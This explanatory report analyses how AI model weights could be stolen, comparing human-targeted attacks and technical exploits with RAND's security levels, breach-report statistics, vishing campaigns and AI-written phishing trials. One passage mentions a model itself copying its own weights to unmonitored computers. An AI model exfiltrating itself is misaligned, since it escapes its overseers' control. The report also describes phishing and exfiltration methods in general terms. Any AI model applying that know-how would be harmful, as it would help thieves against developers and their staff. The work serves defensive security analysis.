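# Human-targeted attacks and technical exploits as routes to stealing AI model weights

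## Model weights, their likely thieves and the two kinds of attack

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it or pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers and sell access only to the models' answers. Some other developers publish their weights, so these "open-weight" models don't need to be stolen.

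Attackers can steal a closed model's weights by two broad routes. The first relies on people. An employee might give a password to a caller who sounds like the IT department, take a bribe, or have joined the company in order to steal. The second exploits flaws in software or hardware and needs no help from insiders. A company defending its weights has to judge which route is more likely to succeed, because vetting staff and repairing software compete for the same budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from other kinds of break-ins and thefts.

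### What a thief gains and what is still missing

Training is the expensive part of making a model, and someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the strongest models at the time. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words or parts of words that language models process.

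Developers monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse certain requests. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that neither protection works on a stolen copy. The developer can monitor only its own service, which the thief no longer uses, and a little further training can remove the refusals.

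The thief still needs computing power and has to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief could obtain both. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Nevo acknowledged that this inference does not always work fully, but called the remaining needs "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights from scratch.

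Computing power limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model more than whether they can use it at all, which affects who would want to steal one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written blog post, Banerjee doubts that anyone would profit by selling public access to a stolen model, since even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. Selling the model to another government might bring in $100 million or more, though less if free open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months. Banerjee sees more value in removing the safeguards and misusing the model for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development, and in obtaining a model before its release, especially one that speeds up AI research. An activist might publish the weights. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since it could copy its own weights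 to computers that nobody monitors.

Most of these motives fit states, and a few fit people with a cause. The list leaves out ransom, though, and a criminal can threaten to publish a model's weights without having the hardware to run it. A stolen model also keeps some of its value after a better one appears. Nevo argued that this depends on the thief's purpose, since a country trying to keep up in AI wants the newest model, while someone planning an atrocity needs only one that is good enough.

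### Distillation is a different thing

News coverage often uses the word "steal" for distillation, in which someone sends a large number of questions to a model through the ordinary customer interface and trains a new model on the answers. The original weights never leave the developer's servers.

Distillation has legitimate uses. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely distil commercial models. American officials object to particular uses of it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to query American models in bulk. In September, three security agencies described "systematic extraction of proprietary functionalities and capabilities",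 as quoted by CyberScoop.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the April accusation as being about foreigners "cracking into" American networks. The method in Axios' account, sending millions of queries through the developer's own interface, does not involve a break-in. A copy of the weights has all of the original model's capabilities, but distillers cannot fully replicate them, according to the White House memo cited by the Examiner.

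RAND nevertheless counts distillation as a way of stealing weights, because it can yield a working equivalent of the model. It also counts model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out its actual weights. Researchers with ordinary customer access have used this method to recover one component, the embedding matrix, of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with some thinking it very easy and others obviously infeasible. Extraction, if it works, is a form of weight theft, but distillation is a separate problem because it can harm a company even when its weights are perfectly secure.

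### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

AI companies and security researchers still discuss weight security in the terms RAND set out in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted by the blog ailabwatch, recommends protection from "RAND SL 2" up to "RAND SL 4" depending on what a model can do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted in May 2026, proposes a standard for the top level. Two months later RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the scheme to secret training methods and leaves the original levels for weights in place.

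The scheme pairs five levels of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), with five levels of defence, called security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. The figures below are upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
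| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

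RAND makes a weaker claim about SL5, its highest security level, than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks that level is meant to stop, or at least most of them. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most of them.

OC3 is an awkward category for comparing human and technical routes because it combines insiders who misuse their authorised access with outside gangs of ten professional hackers. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A lone disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than the gang but far better access. A company that reports "SL3" therefore tells outsiders roughly how much protection it has, but very little about how it divided its effort between staff and software.

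The levels are also cumulative, so an OC4 agency can do whatever an OC3 gang can. RAND describes such an agency as having both hackers and specialists in recruiting human sources. It can try both routes and use whichever works.

### Thirty-eight techniques in nine categories

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, single techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The team included a technique if it found a real case of its use or, failing that, if enough experts vouched for it. Experts then scored how feasible each technique is for each level of attacker.

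The nine categories are not divided by whether an attack targets people or machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that some categories group techniques by target, some by method and some by the access required. For example, social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) appears under stolen credentials, not human intelligence. The last column below therefore reclassifies the categories as human, technical or both; "both" means that a category contains human and technical techniques, or techniques that can be either.

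| RAND category | Vectors | Examples | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Unpatched software; zero-days (flaws the maker does not know of or has not fixed) | Technical |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking encryption; forging login certificates | Technical |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Misconfigured storage; forgotten copies of the weights | Technical |
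| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; model extraction | Technical |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate | Human |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering; password guessing | Both |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching computers cut off from the internet; wiretaps | Both |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Infected USB sticks left in a car park; armed break-in | Both |
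| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampered software updates; suppliers with access to data | Both |

Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, 16 are in technical categories, five are in the human category and 17 are in categories that include both. These counts don't show how likely each kind of attack is, because they depend on how finely RAND divided each subject. It split physical intrusion into seven techniques but grouped bribery, favours and ideological recruitment into one. Armed break-ins and military takeovers fit neither kind well, since they depend on force against a building.

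### Sorting an attack by its decisive step

Real operations chain several of these techniques together. Nearly every intrusion involves both people and software, so an attack can be classified by its decisive step, the one that gets the attacker past a barrier that would otherwise have held, rather than by whether it involved either.

In a human-targeted attack, the decisive step is something a person does. The attacker may deceive, pay or pressure that person, or plant them in the organization. The person may also act unprompted, as when an angry researcher leaves with a file. In a technical exploit, the decisive step uses a flaw in software or hardware, and the attacker does not need to deceive anyone inside or win their cooperation. A route is mixed if it needs both a human and a technical step, or if nobody knows which step was decisive.

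Stealing a password by phishing is a human-targeted attack, even when the fake login page is clever. An employee follows a link in a fraudulent email and types the password into a copy of the company's login page, and the attacker signs in with it. The login software works as intended, since it is meant to admit anyone with the right password. The attack succeeds because the employee believes the email.

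An attack in which a bribed engineer installs malware is also human-targeted, even though malicious code does the copying. The engineer has permission to install programs, and the code exploits no flaw. The attack depends on the bribe but not on that particular program, which another could replace. The route is mixed if the engineer can reach only an office laptop and the malware needs a zero-day to get from there to the servers that hold the weights, because then neither the bribe nor the flaw is enough alone.

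The hardest case to classify is a storage server that someone left open to the internet by mistake. Under the rule, reading from it is a technical exploit, because the attacker found a badly configured system and never dealt with the person who made the mistake. One could still reasonably call the mistake a human failure. RAND draws a similar boundary and keeps careless mistakes out of its human intelligence category. In one collection RAND cites, of more than 20,000 American data breaches, over 11 percent involved an organisation disclosing information unintentionally, so counting mistakes as "human" would make the human share noticeably larger.

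When an attacker uses a stolen login, how they obtained it determines whether the theft counts as human-targeted or technical. The description "the attacker used valid credentials" omits this. At Uber in 2022, the attacker deceived an employee, so the theft was human-targeted. At the password company LastPass, the theft was technical because attackers exploited an old flaw in media software on an employee's home computer and recorded the password as the employee typed it.

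Often nobody finds out how a login was stolen. Analysts should therefore count the unexplained cases first as deception and then as technical theft, and report the range. In a hypothetical set of 100 break-ins, 30 began with deception, 40 with a software flaw and 30 with stolen logins of unknown origin. The human share is then between 30 percent, if all the unexplained logins were stolen by technical means, and 60 percent, if all were stolen by deception. The technical share is between 40 and 70 percent. Because the ranges overlap, analysts couldn't tell from these figures which route was more common. To narrow the ranges, they would need better records of how the logins were stolen rather than a larger sample with the same proportion unexplained.

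### The four steps of a theft

An outside thief has to get in, reach the weights, copy them out, and stay unnoticed for long enough to finish.

Initial access means gaining a foothold, perhaps on an employee's laptop or a neglected server. That foothold seldom comes with permission to read the weights, so the intruder has to move through the network, collecting more logins or exploiting more flaws, and may then find the weights encrypted. RAND's experts worried about shortcuts such as "break glass" accounts, which let certain operations or legal staff reach sensitive material in an emergency, and spare copies of the weights that a research team made and forgot.

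Weights differ most from other commonly stolen data at the exfiltration stage, when the thief copies the file out. A stolen customer list may fit in an email, but the weights of a leading model can run to terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that the volume makes the attacker's job harder. At one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer. At ten megabits per second, a rate less likely to stand out, they take more than 18 days. Because the thief can trade speed for stealth, some defenders want to limit outgoing data. Legitimate traffic still gives the attacker some cover, since a popular model answers an enormous number of requests every day, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out.

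A thief must also stay unnoticed during the other three steps. According to Nevo, the intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, were inside their victims' networks for about 14 months before they were discovered. Stealing weights takes much less time, but a thief who is detected halfway through the transfer may get only part of a file.

An insider can skip some of these steps. An engineer with a company account but no permission to read the weights starts at the second step. A researcher who works with the weights directly starts at the third, and may not need the network connection that defenders are watching. The 2025 paper on detecting exfiltration studies a compromised server that tries to send weights out. It explicitly excludes uploading them through a developer's laptop and carrying off the device that holds them, both of which an insider is well placed to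 do. Counts of how intruders first got in will also omit researchers who already had access.

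## What breach reports say about how intruders get in

With no confirmed theft of model weights to study, the closest evidence on which route works comes from other break-ins. Exploited software flaws are the most common starting point in each of two annual reports, at just under a third of cases. In break-ins to cloud services, however, deceived employees and insiders account for about half of cases and software flaws for only 6 percent.

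### Where the cases come from

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the larger of the two reports. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Over 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party.

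*M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws only on the casework of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Its staff spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. The sample is narrower than Verizon's, but the evidence is more direct because Mandiant's own investigators examined the victims' systems, whereas Verizon often has to rely on other people's summaries.

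The mix of victims and attacks also differs. Among Verizon's victims of known size, about 94 percent were small or medium-sized organisations, with up to roughly 1,000 employees. High-tech companies were the largest group in Mandiant's cases, at 17 percent. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, featured in 48 percent of Verizon's breaches but only 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations.

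### How break-ins begin

Leaving out breaches that staff caused by mistake or by misusing their own access, Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Another 16 percent began with phishing, 13 percent with credential abuse (logging in with someone else's password or similar credentials), and 6 percent with pretexting. Verizon uses "pretexting" only for a live exchange in which the attacker plays a part, such as a phone call from a supposed colleague. The remaining 34 percent began in other ways.

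Credential abuse had led the previous year's list at 22 percent, but three points of its fall came about because Verizon started counting pretexting separately. Phishing stayed at 16 percent and pretexting barely changed. The figures therefore show a rise in exploitation but no drop in attacks that trick people, although Verizon's website sums up the year with the line "Hackers are shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems."

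Part of the rise may also have occurred because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data for this edition to cover more large extortion and espionage campaigns, which can use one flaw against many victims. In 2025 a criminal group used a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company, to compromise more than 100 organisations. In breach statistics, this counts as more than 100 successes for the technical route, although the attackers needed only one way in. A hundred cases are a small share of 22,000, but the same multiple counting happens with every widely used product that turns out to have a serious flaw.

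In the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, exploits accounted for 32 percent of cases and ranked first for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee, came second at 11 percent. Email phishing fell to 6 percent, from 14 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2022.

Verizon and Mandiant differ on which kind of deception is more common. In Verizon's data, phishing outnumbers pretexting by almost three to one, while in Mandiant's, telephone calls outnumber emails by almost two to one. In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, links the decline of email phishing to better automated defences. If that is right, the difference could arise because mass emails still work against small firms with weak filtering, while attackers have to telephone well-protected firms.

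Getting in is also only the first part of an intrusion. Credential abuse began 13 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report but appeared at some stage in 39 percent. Exploited flaws appeared at some stage in 32 percent, almost exactly the share they began. So attackers use exploits mostly to get in, and then move around inside with stolen logins. Verizon also examined a smaller set of incidents with enough detail to trace how intruders gained higher permissions. Intruders exploited a flaw for this purpose in only 9 percent of those incidents and copied login details from a Windows computer's memory in 20 percent.

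An intruder could exploit an AI company's forgotten web server and still not reach its models if no login on that server gave useful access to other systems. The 31 percent measures how often exploits provide a foothold, and probably overstates how often they are the decisive step. When another step was decisive, the attack wasn't necessarily human-targeted, because an intruder can copy a password from a computer's memory without deceiving anyone.

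### The "human element" in 62 percent of breaches

Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62 percent of breaches, a figure that security companies often quote when they sell staff training. It includes any breach in which a person's unintended contribution played a part at any stage. The 31 percent for exploits comes from a count of how breaches began, with one starting point per breach, so the same breach can be included in both figures.

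Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access server, finds an administrator's password there and uses it to open the file store. This breach counts toward the 31 percent because it began with an exploit, and it can also count toward the 62 percent because it involved a stolen password.

Stolen passwords seem to make up much of the larger figure. The 2025 edition put the total at 60 percent and broke it down in a chart, which DomainTools, a seller of internet domain data, has reproduced. Credential abuse was involved in 32 percent of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23 percent, errors in 14 percent and people running malware in 7 percent. These add up to 76 percent, more than the total, so many breaches must have involved more than one of them.

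Two of the four components do not clearly count as attacks on people. Malware can steal a password without deceiving anyone, as happened at LastPass. An error may involve no attacker, and among the breaches that Verizon classes as errors, the most common kind is data sent to the wrong recipient.

Verizon's 62 percent figure covers only the "non-intentional" human element, so it excludes employees who deliberately steal. An AI company might worry most about such an employee, for example a researcher who steals a model's weights. The same report found that 21 percent of breaches involved a social attack at any stage, which is a better measure of how often attackers succeed by deceiving people.

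### Both datasets sorted by decisive step

The table below sorts the ways intruders first got in, as listed in the breach reports, into human-targeted, technical, and mixed or unknown. Phishing, pretexting and insiders count as human-targeted, and exploits count as technical. Stolen credentials count as mixed or unknown because the reports don't establish how the attacker got them. Mandiant's definition of stolen credentials typically covers cases where the first sign of an intrusion is the attacker logging in with a valid account.

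Several of Mandiant's other categories are just as hard to classify as human-targeted or technical. "Prior compromise" means one group used a foothold that another had gained. "Web compromise" covers malicious advertisements and legitimate websites that attackers have taken over. "Other" includes both SQL injection, which attacks databases through badly written software, and ClickFix, which uses a web page to trick visitors into pasting a harmful command into their own computers.

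| Dataset | Human-targeted | Technical | Mixed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches other than error and misuse | 22% (phishing 16, pretexting 6) | 31% | 47% (credential abuse 13, all others 34) |
| Mandiant, all investigations with a known entry route | 23% (voice phishing 11, email phishing 6, insiders 6) | 32% | 45% (prior compromise 10, stolen credentials 9, web compromise 8, third parties 5, other 13) |
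| Mandiant, cloud compromises | 52% (voice phishing 23, email phishing 15, insiders 14) | 6% | 42% (third parties 17, stolen credentials 16, other 9) |

The first two rows are nearly identical, even though they cover different victims. In both, the technical route leads by nine points and the last column is larger than either of the others. In Mandiant's overall figures, exploits and similar attacks would account for 77 percent of cases if every unresolved case were technical, while the human share would be 68 percent if they were all human-targeted. The range for Verizon's figures is much the same. Exploits lead among the cases that investigators could classify, but the unclassified cases could easily reverse that lead.

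Verizon's row also leaves out insiders. Adding back the 766 breaches it classes as deliberate misuse would raise the human share to about 25 percent and lower the technical share to 30 percent. Even 25 percent overstates the human share, because where Verizon knew the motive for misuse, it was convenience in 60 percent of cases, as when an employee emails company files home to keep working.

Many of the unresolved "prior compromise" cases may have begun with a deceived employee. Kutscher reports that the groups who gain a foothold and pass it on to others often use malicious advertisements or ClickFix, both of which work by fooling someone. Stolen credentials are harder to classify, because Verizon lists phishing, password-stealing malware and data from earlier breaches as possible origins and says that the real one is often unknown.

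Verizon tried to trace ransomware attacks back to leaked passwords by matching victims with earlier leaks of their passwords. Among victims with a leak in the preceding year, half had one within the 95 days before the attack became public. This timing doesn't show that the leaks led to the attacks, because leaks were common enough that many would precede an attack by chance. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones about 20.

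### Why the order reverses in the cloud

Mandiant reports that voice phishing is the most common way into cloud services (computers and software that a company rents over the internet), at 23 percent of break-ins. Third parties follow at 17 percent, stolen credentials at 16 percent, email phishing at 15 percent and insiders at 14 percent. Exploits, the most common route overall, account for 6 percent of cloud break-ins.

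This is the only row of the table where the unresolved cases can't change the ranking. Deception and insiders make up 52 percent of cases, so technical exploits could account for at most 48 percent. If the stolen credentials came from deceived employees, the human share would be 68 percent.

This is probably because the cloud provider does much of the software maintenance, which leaves fewer neglected servers for an intruder to find. But the login page is open to the whole internet, and anyone who can log in can reach the customer's data. The customer's staff also decide which outside programs may connect to that data.

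A campaign in the first half of 2025 shows how little technical skill an intrusion can require. Attackers whom Mandiant calls UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over login details and approve an application that looked like a legitimate business tool but was controlled by the attackers. Because an authorised user had approved it, the application gave the attackers access to the organisation's data without their having to exploit a software flaw. Victims later received extortion demands.

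Third parties rank high for a related reason. Cloud programs often connect to one another using tokens, which are digital keys that keep a person or program logged in without entering a password again. According to Kutscher, attackers break into a software supplier, collect the tokens it holds for its customers, and use them to enter the customers' accounts. Such an attack counts as human-targeted or technical depending on how the attackers got into the supplier, which the customer may never learn.

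Cloud figures are relevant because AI companies rent a great deal of computing power, but the figures only partly apply to the theft of model weights. UNC6040 needed just an ordinary employee's permission to steal records from a business application, whereas few employees can approve the copying of a leading model's weights.

### Spies and technology companies

A state trying to steal weights will behave more like other spies than like a ransomware gang. Verizon finds social engineering in about 25 percent of incidents with an espionage motive, and a social attack in 21 percent of all breaches. Spies therefore seem to deceive people about as often as other attackers do, although they may spend longer on it. Some pose as recruiters to build a relationship with an employee.

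Verizon breaks down intruders' motives and first steps for six industries, which gives an indirect view of how much spies rely on exploits.

| Industry | Espionage motive | Began with exploit | Began with phishing | Began with credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% | 9% | 14% |
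| Education | 21% | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Public administration | 33% | 40% | 20% | 8% |

Exploits are much more common in the four industries where spies are active, while phishing shows no such pattern. The regional pattern looks similar. Exploits began 30 percent of breaches in North America, where 3 percent of breaches had an espionage motive, and 42 percent in Asia and the Pacific, where 36 percent did.

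Espionage does not explain the whole difference. Suppose that in every industry, 21 percent of breaches without an espionage motive begin with an exploit, which is the average for healthcare and finance. For retail to reach 42 percent overall, more than 100 percent of its espionage breaches would have to begin with an exploit, which is impossible. The same is true of manufacturing. Something else about these industries, perhaps the software they use, must also be raising the figure. For public administration, the assumption gives a possible result, with exploits beginning roughly four in five espionage breaches. This is a guess, since the assumption fails for retail and manufacturing, but it fits the general picture of spies tending to use technical routes.

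Verizon's label for highly sensitive information, "secrets", is the nearest equivalent to model weights. Attackers obtained secrets in 31 percent of the breaches Verizon classes as social engineering, but in only 13 percent of those it classes as system intrusion, its category for complex hacking. Espionage was also more common among the social engineering breaches, at 25 percent compared with 12 percent.

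The main cause is probably ransomware, which appears in 77 percent of system intrusions. If the percentages hold for every breach in each group, system intrusions still led to more thefts of secrets in total, roughly 1,800 compared with 1,200 for social engineering. That is only 1.5 times as many, although the dataset contains more than three times as many system intrusions. System intrusion is also not a purely technical category, since attackers used stolen logins in it as often as exploits.

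Technology companies are harder to examine. Verizon's closest category is the "Information" sector, which includes software publishers but also telecoms and media companies. The sector had 1,099 breaches, and 16 percent of those with a known motive involved espionage. Verizon doesn't report how intruders first got in for this sector. Social engineering is not among the sector's three most common kinds of breach, but one of those three is "Everything Else", the category for cases with too little detail to classify. High-tech companies are Mandiant's largest group of clients, but Mandiant includes them only in its overall percentages and doesn't break out their figures.

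### Data that put other routes first

Counting a different stage of the attack can change the ranking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had caught seeking help with malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing was the most common method of initial access they asked about, at 44 percent, followed by exploiting flaws at 32 percent.

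Those figures show what attackers wanted to try, whereas Verizon's data covers breaches that succeeded, and in those exploits were almost twice as common as phishing. Phishing is easy to attempt, especially with AI to help write in the victim's language, so it attracts many beginners. Its share of breaches has hardly changed in recent years, which led Verizon to suggest that AI assistance may not be making it more successful against organisations. Anthropic's sample also includes few serious attackers. Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of the 793 as a high or critical risk, and it could include only attackers who used its service and got caught.

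The ranking is different again in Kutscher's breakdown of Mandiant's ransomware cases, where the leading route is prior compromise at 30 percent, double its share in 2024. Ransomware gangs increasingly leave the break-in to specialists. Verizon examined offers from brokers who sell such access and found a typical price of about $700 for an ordinary user's account and $1,300 for an administrator's. An organisation that looks up how its ransomware attackers got in may therefore learn only that someone else had broken in earlier.

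### Break-ins missing from the data

Mandiant's percentages may understate how often patient spies get in through exploits, because they cover only cases with an identified entry route. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, malware that attackers install on network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. The attackers deliberately seek out this kind of equipment, and Mandiant associates them with exploiting unpublished flaws.

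Other spies are never found. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 52 percent of organisations detected the intrusion themselves, outsiders such as the police or security companies alerted 34 percent, and the attackers announced themselves to 14 percent, usually with a ransom note. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, but spies have good reason to stay hidden. Espionage intrusions had lasted a median of 122 days when discovered, compared with 14 days for all cases. Nobody knows how many are still running undetected, or whether those intruders used the same routes as the ones who were found.

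Most of Verizon's victims of known size are small organisations, and many were breached by attackers who search the internet for any vulnerable system. A company with valuable secrets faces attackers who have chosen it specifically and will keep trying. Mandiant's clients are probably more like such a company, but they are still limited to organisations that noticed a break-in and could pay for an investigation. Neither report tracks failed attempts, so neither shows how likely an attack is to succeed. An exploit share of 32 percent could mean that exploits usually work but are rarely tried, or that they usually fail but are tried extremely often.

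Both datasets also end no later than 2025. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Verizon's analysts finished their report in spring 2026 and warned of rapid advances in using AI to find and exploit flaws, but their cases were too old to reflect those advances. Technical exploits could account for a larger share of intrusions today, although defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first.

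Breach reports probably cover insiders less well than any other group. An employee who copies files they are allowed to open sets off few alarms, and the employer may discover the theft only when a competitor uses the material. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people who resign from sensitive posts, and says this simple check has exposed numerous breaches that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. An employer that does find out may turn to its lawyers and never call an incident-response firm. The insiders in Mandiant's 6 percent are therefore an unusual selection, and most were North Korean IT workers who had used false identities to get hired and earn money for their government. Long-serving employees who take something valuable when they leave hardly appear in these figures, even if they are common.

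## Deceiving employees into giving up access

An attacker picks an employee, invents a pretext (a believable reason for making contact) and uses it to obtain a login, a session or an approval. A login is a password plus any second proof the company requires, such as a code from the employee's phone. A session is the state of being signed in, which the browser maintains with a stored token that an attacker can copy. An approval is a click that lets a new device or program into the employee's account. The attacker then uses the employee's permissions to look for something more valuable.

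### Emails, calls and false contacts

Email phishing takes the least effort, because one message can go to thousands of people and the attacker needs only a few to respond. A telephone call is harder to filter, since no software checks it before it reaches the employee, and the caller can notice the employee's doubts and answer them. Mandiant counts the two separately because it considers attacks in which a live person steers the conversation much more resistant to automated defences.

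The caller may instead ring the company's help desk and pretend to be an employee who cannot log in. Mandiant reports that UNC3944, a group that overlaps with the criminals known as Scattered Spider, has asked help-desk staff to reset passwords and change the settings for the second proof of identity. The attacker never contacts the employee whose account is being taken over, so that employee's caution makes no difference. The help-desk worker is in a difficult position because the job is to restore access quickly, and most callers who say they have lost their phone are telling the truth.

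False job offers and research contacts take longer, because the attacker builds up trust before asking for anything risky. A recruiter or a fellow researcher has ordinary reasons to ask what someone works on, send a document and suggest a call. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described campaigns of this kind against American AI policy experts. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hackers approached the experts under the names of prominent people and then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) names a former White House official and an Anthropic employee among the people they impersonated. Policy experts are unlikely to have access to model weights, but some of them correspond with people at AI labs, who would be much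 less likely to doubt a message from a real contact's account than one from a stranger.

Callers can now use AI-generated voices. In a listening test reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants distinguished AI-generated scam calls from human recordings with 37.5 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They often mistook AI clips with deliberate hesitations and breathing for human speech, and they mistook clean, monotone human recordings for AI. Staff who listen for a robotic voice may therefore do worse than staff who ignore the voice and call back on a number they already know.

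### The BlackFile calls of 2026

In early 2026 a criminal group calling itself BlackFile began phoning employees at companies in North America, Australia and Britain. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan et al., 2026), an investigation by Google's threat intelligence staff, reports that the group targeted dozens of organisations and that the break-ins did not depend on a flaw in any vendor's product.

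The group hired people to call employees, often on their personal mobile phones, which the company's security tools don't cover. The callers said they were from IT and that the employee had to switch to passkeys (a newer way of logging in) or update the second login step. This gave the employee a reason to visit an unfamiliar web page and made any security alerts that followed seem like part of the change.

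The web page was a copy of the company's login page. As the employee typed a username and password, the attackers entered them on the real page. The real page then asked for a code or a tap on the employee's phone, and the employee supplied it, believing this was part of the setup. Once logged in, the attackers immediately registered their own device as a second proof of identity, so they could log in again without the employee's help.

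Many companies let one login open all of an employee's work programs, so a single account gave the attackers access to shared files, customer records and support tickets. They searched for words such as "confidential" and used scripts to copy what they found. In one case they took more than a million files. Some of the copying reused the stolen session in a way that the victim's logs recorded as file views, not downloads. Ransom demands usually started in the millions of dollars and often fell to the low six figures once a victim negotiated.

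This was a human-targeted attack because the decisive step was the employee supplying the code. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes the same combination of calls, copied login pages and newly registered devices in thefts carried out under the name ShinyHunters, which Google's investigators consider a separate operation.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Targeted emails used to be slow to produce because someone had to research each recipient. Several trials have tested whether language models can do that research.

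*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of AI-written phishing emails on 101 students and others from around universities, who had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails. The researchers' software searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email from it. Of the people who received these fully automated emails, 54 percent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56 percent for AI emails with some human help and 12 percent for an ordinary scam email.

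Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54 percent is nearly 20 points either way. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the software wrote a separate one for each recipient. The trial shows that automated emails can work very well on people with little reason for suspicion, but it didn't compare the software with a skilled person who had studied the target.

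A much larger trial found lower rates, and a human clearly outperformed the models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Starting with only email addresses, small open-weight models summarised online information about each person, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. Of the 3,310 people in the personalised group, 10.0 percent clicked. Generic emails had a click rate of about 4 percent, whether a person or a model had written them. Emails from a researcher who spent seven minutes on each target had a rate of 24.2 percent, though only 99 people received them.

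Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this estimate is probably too high. Most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and those people may differ in other ways. In small control groups of staff about whom it had found information, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked on the generic emails, which suggests that personalisation comes closer to doubling the rate.

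The 10 percent figure may be too low for an attack on an unprepared company. The university trained its staff regularly and had warned everyone that an exercise was coming, and the study used models far weaker than today's. But AI researchers may be warier than university staff.

Each personalised email took about 45 seconds of computing and cost roughly three cents, so an attacker could send one to every employee of a 2,000-person company for about $60. The researchers had arranged for their emails to bypass the university's spam filter, but this probably had little effect on the results, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it on the attacks.

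More information about the target did not always help. The people with the most material online were the least likely to click, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. Participants said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time when an email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0 percent of the time when the model also had their role, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project. But the study also found that wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

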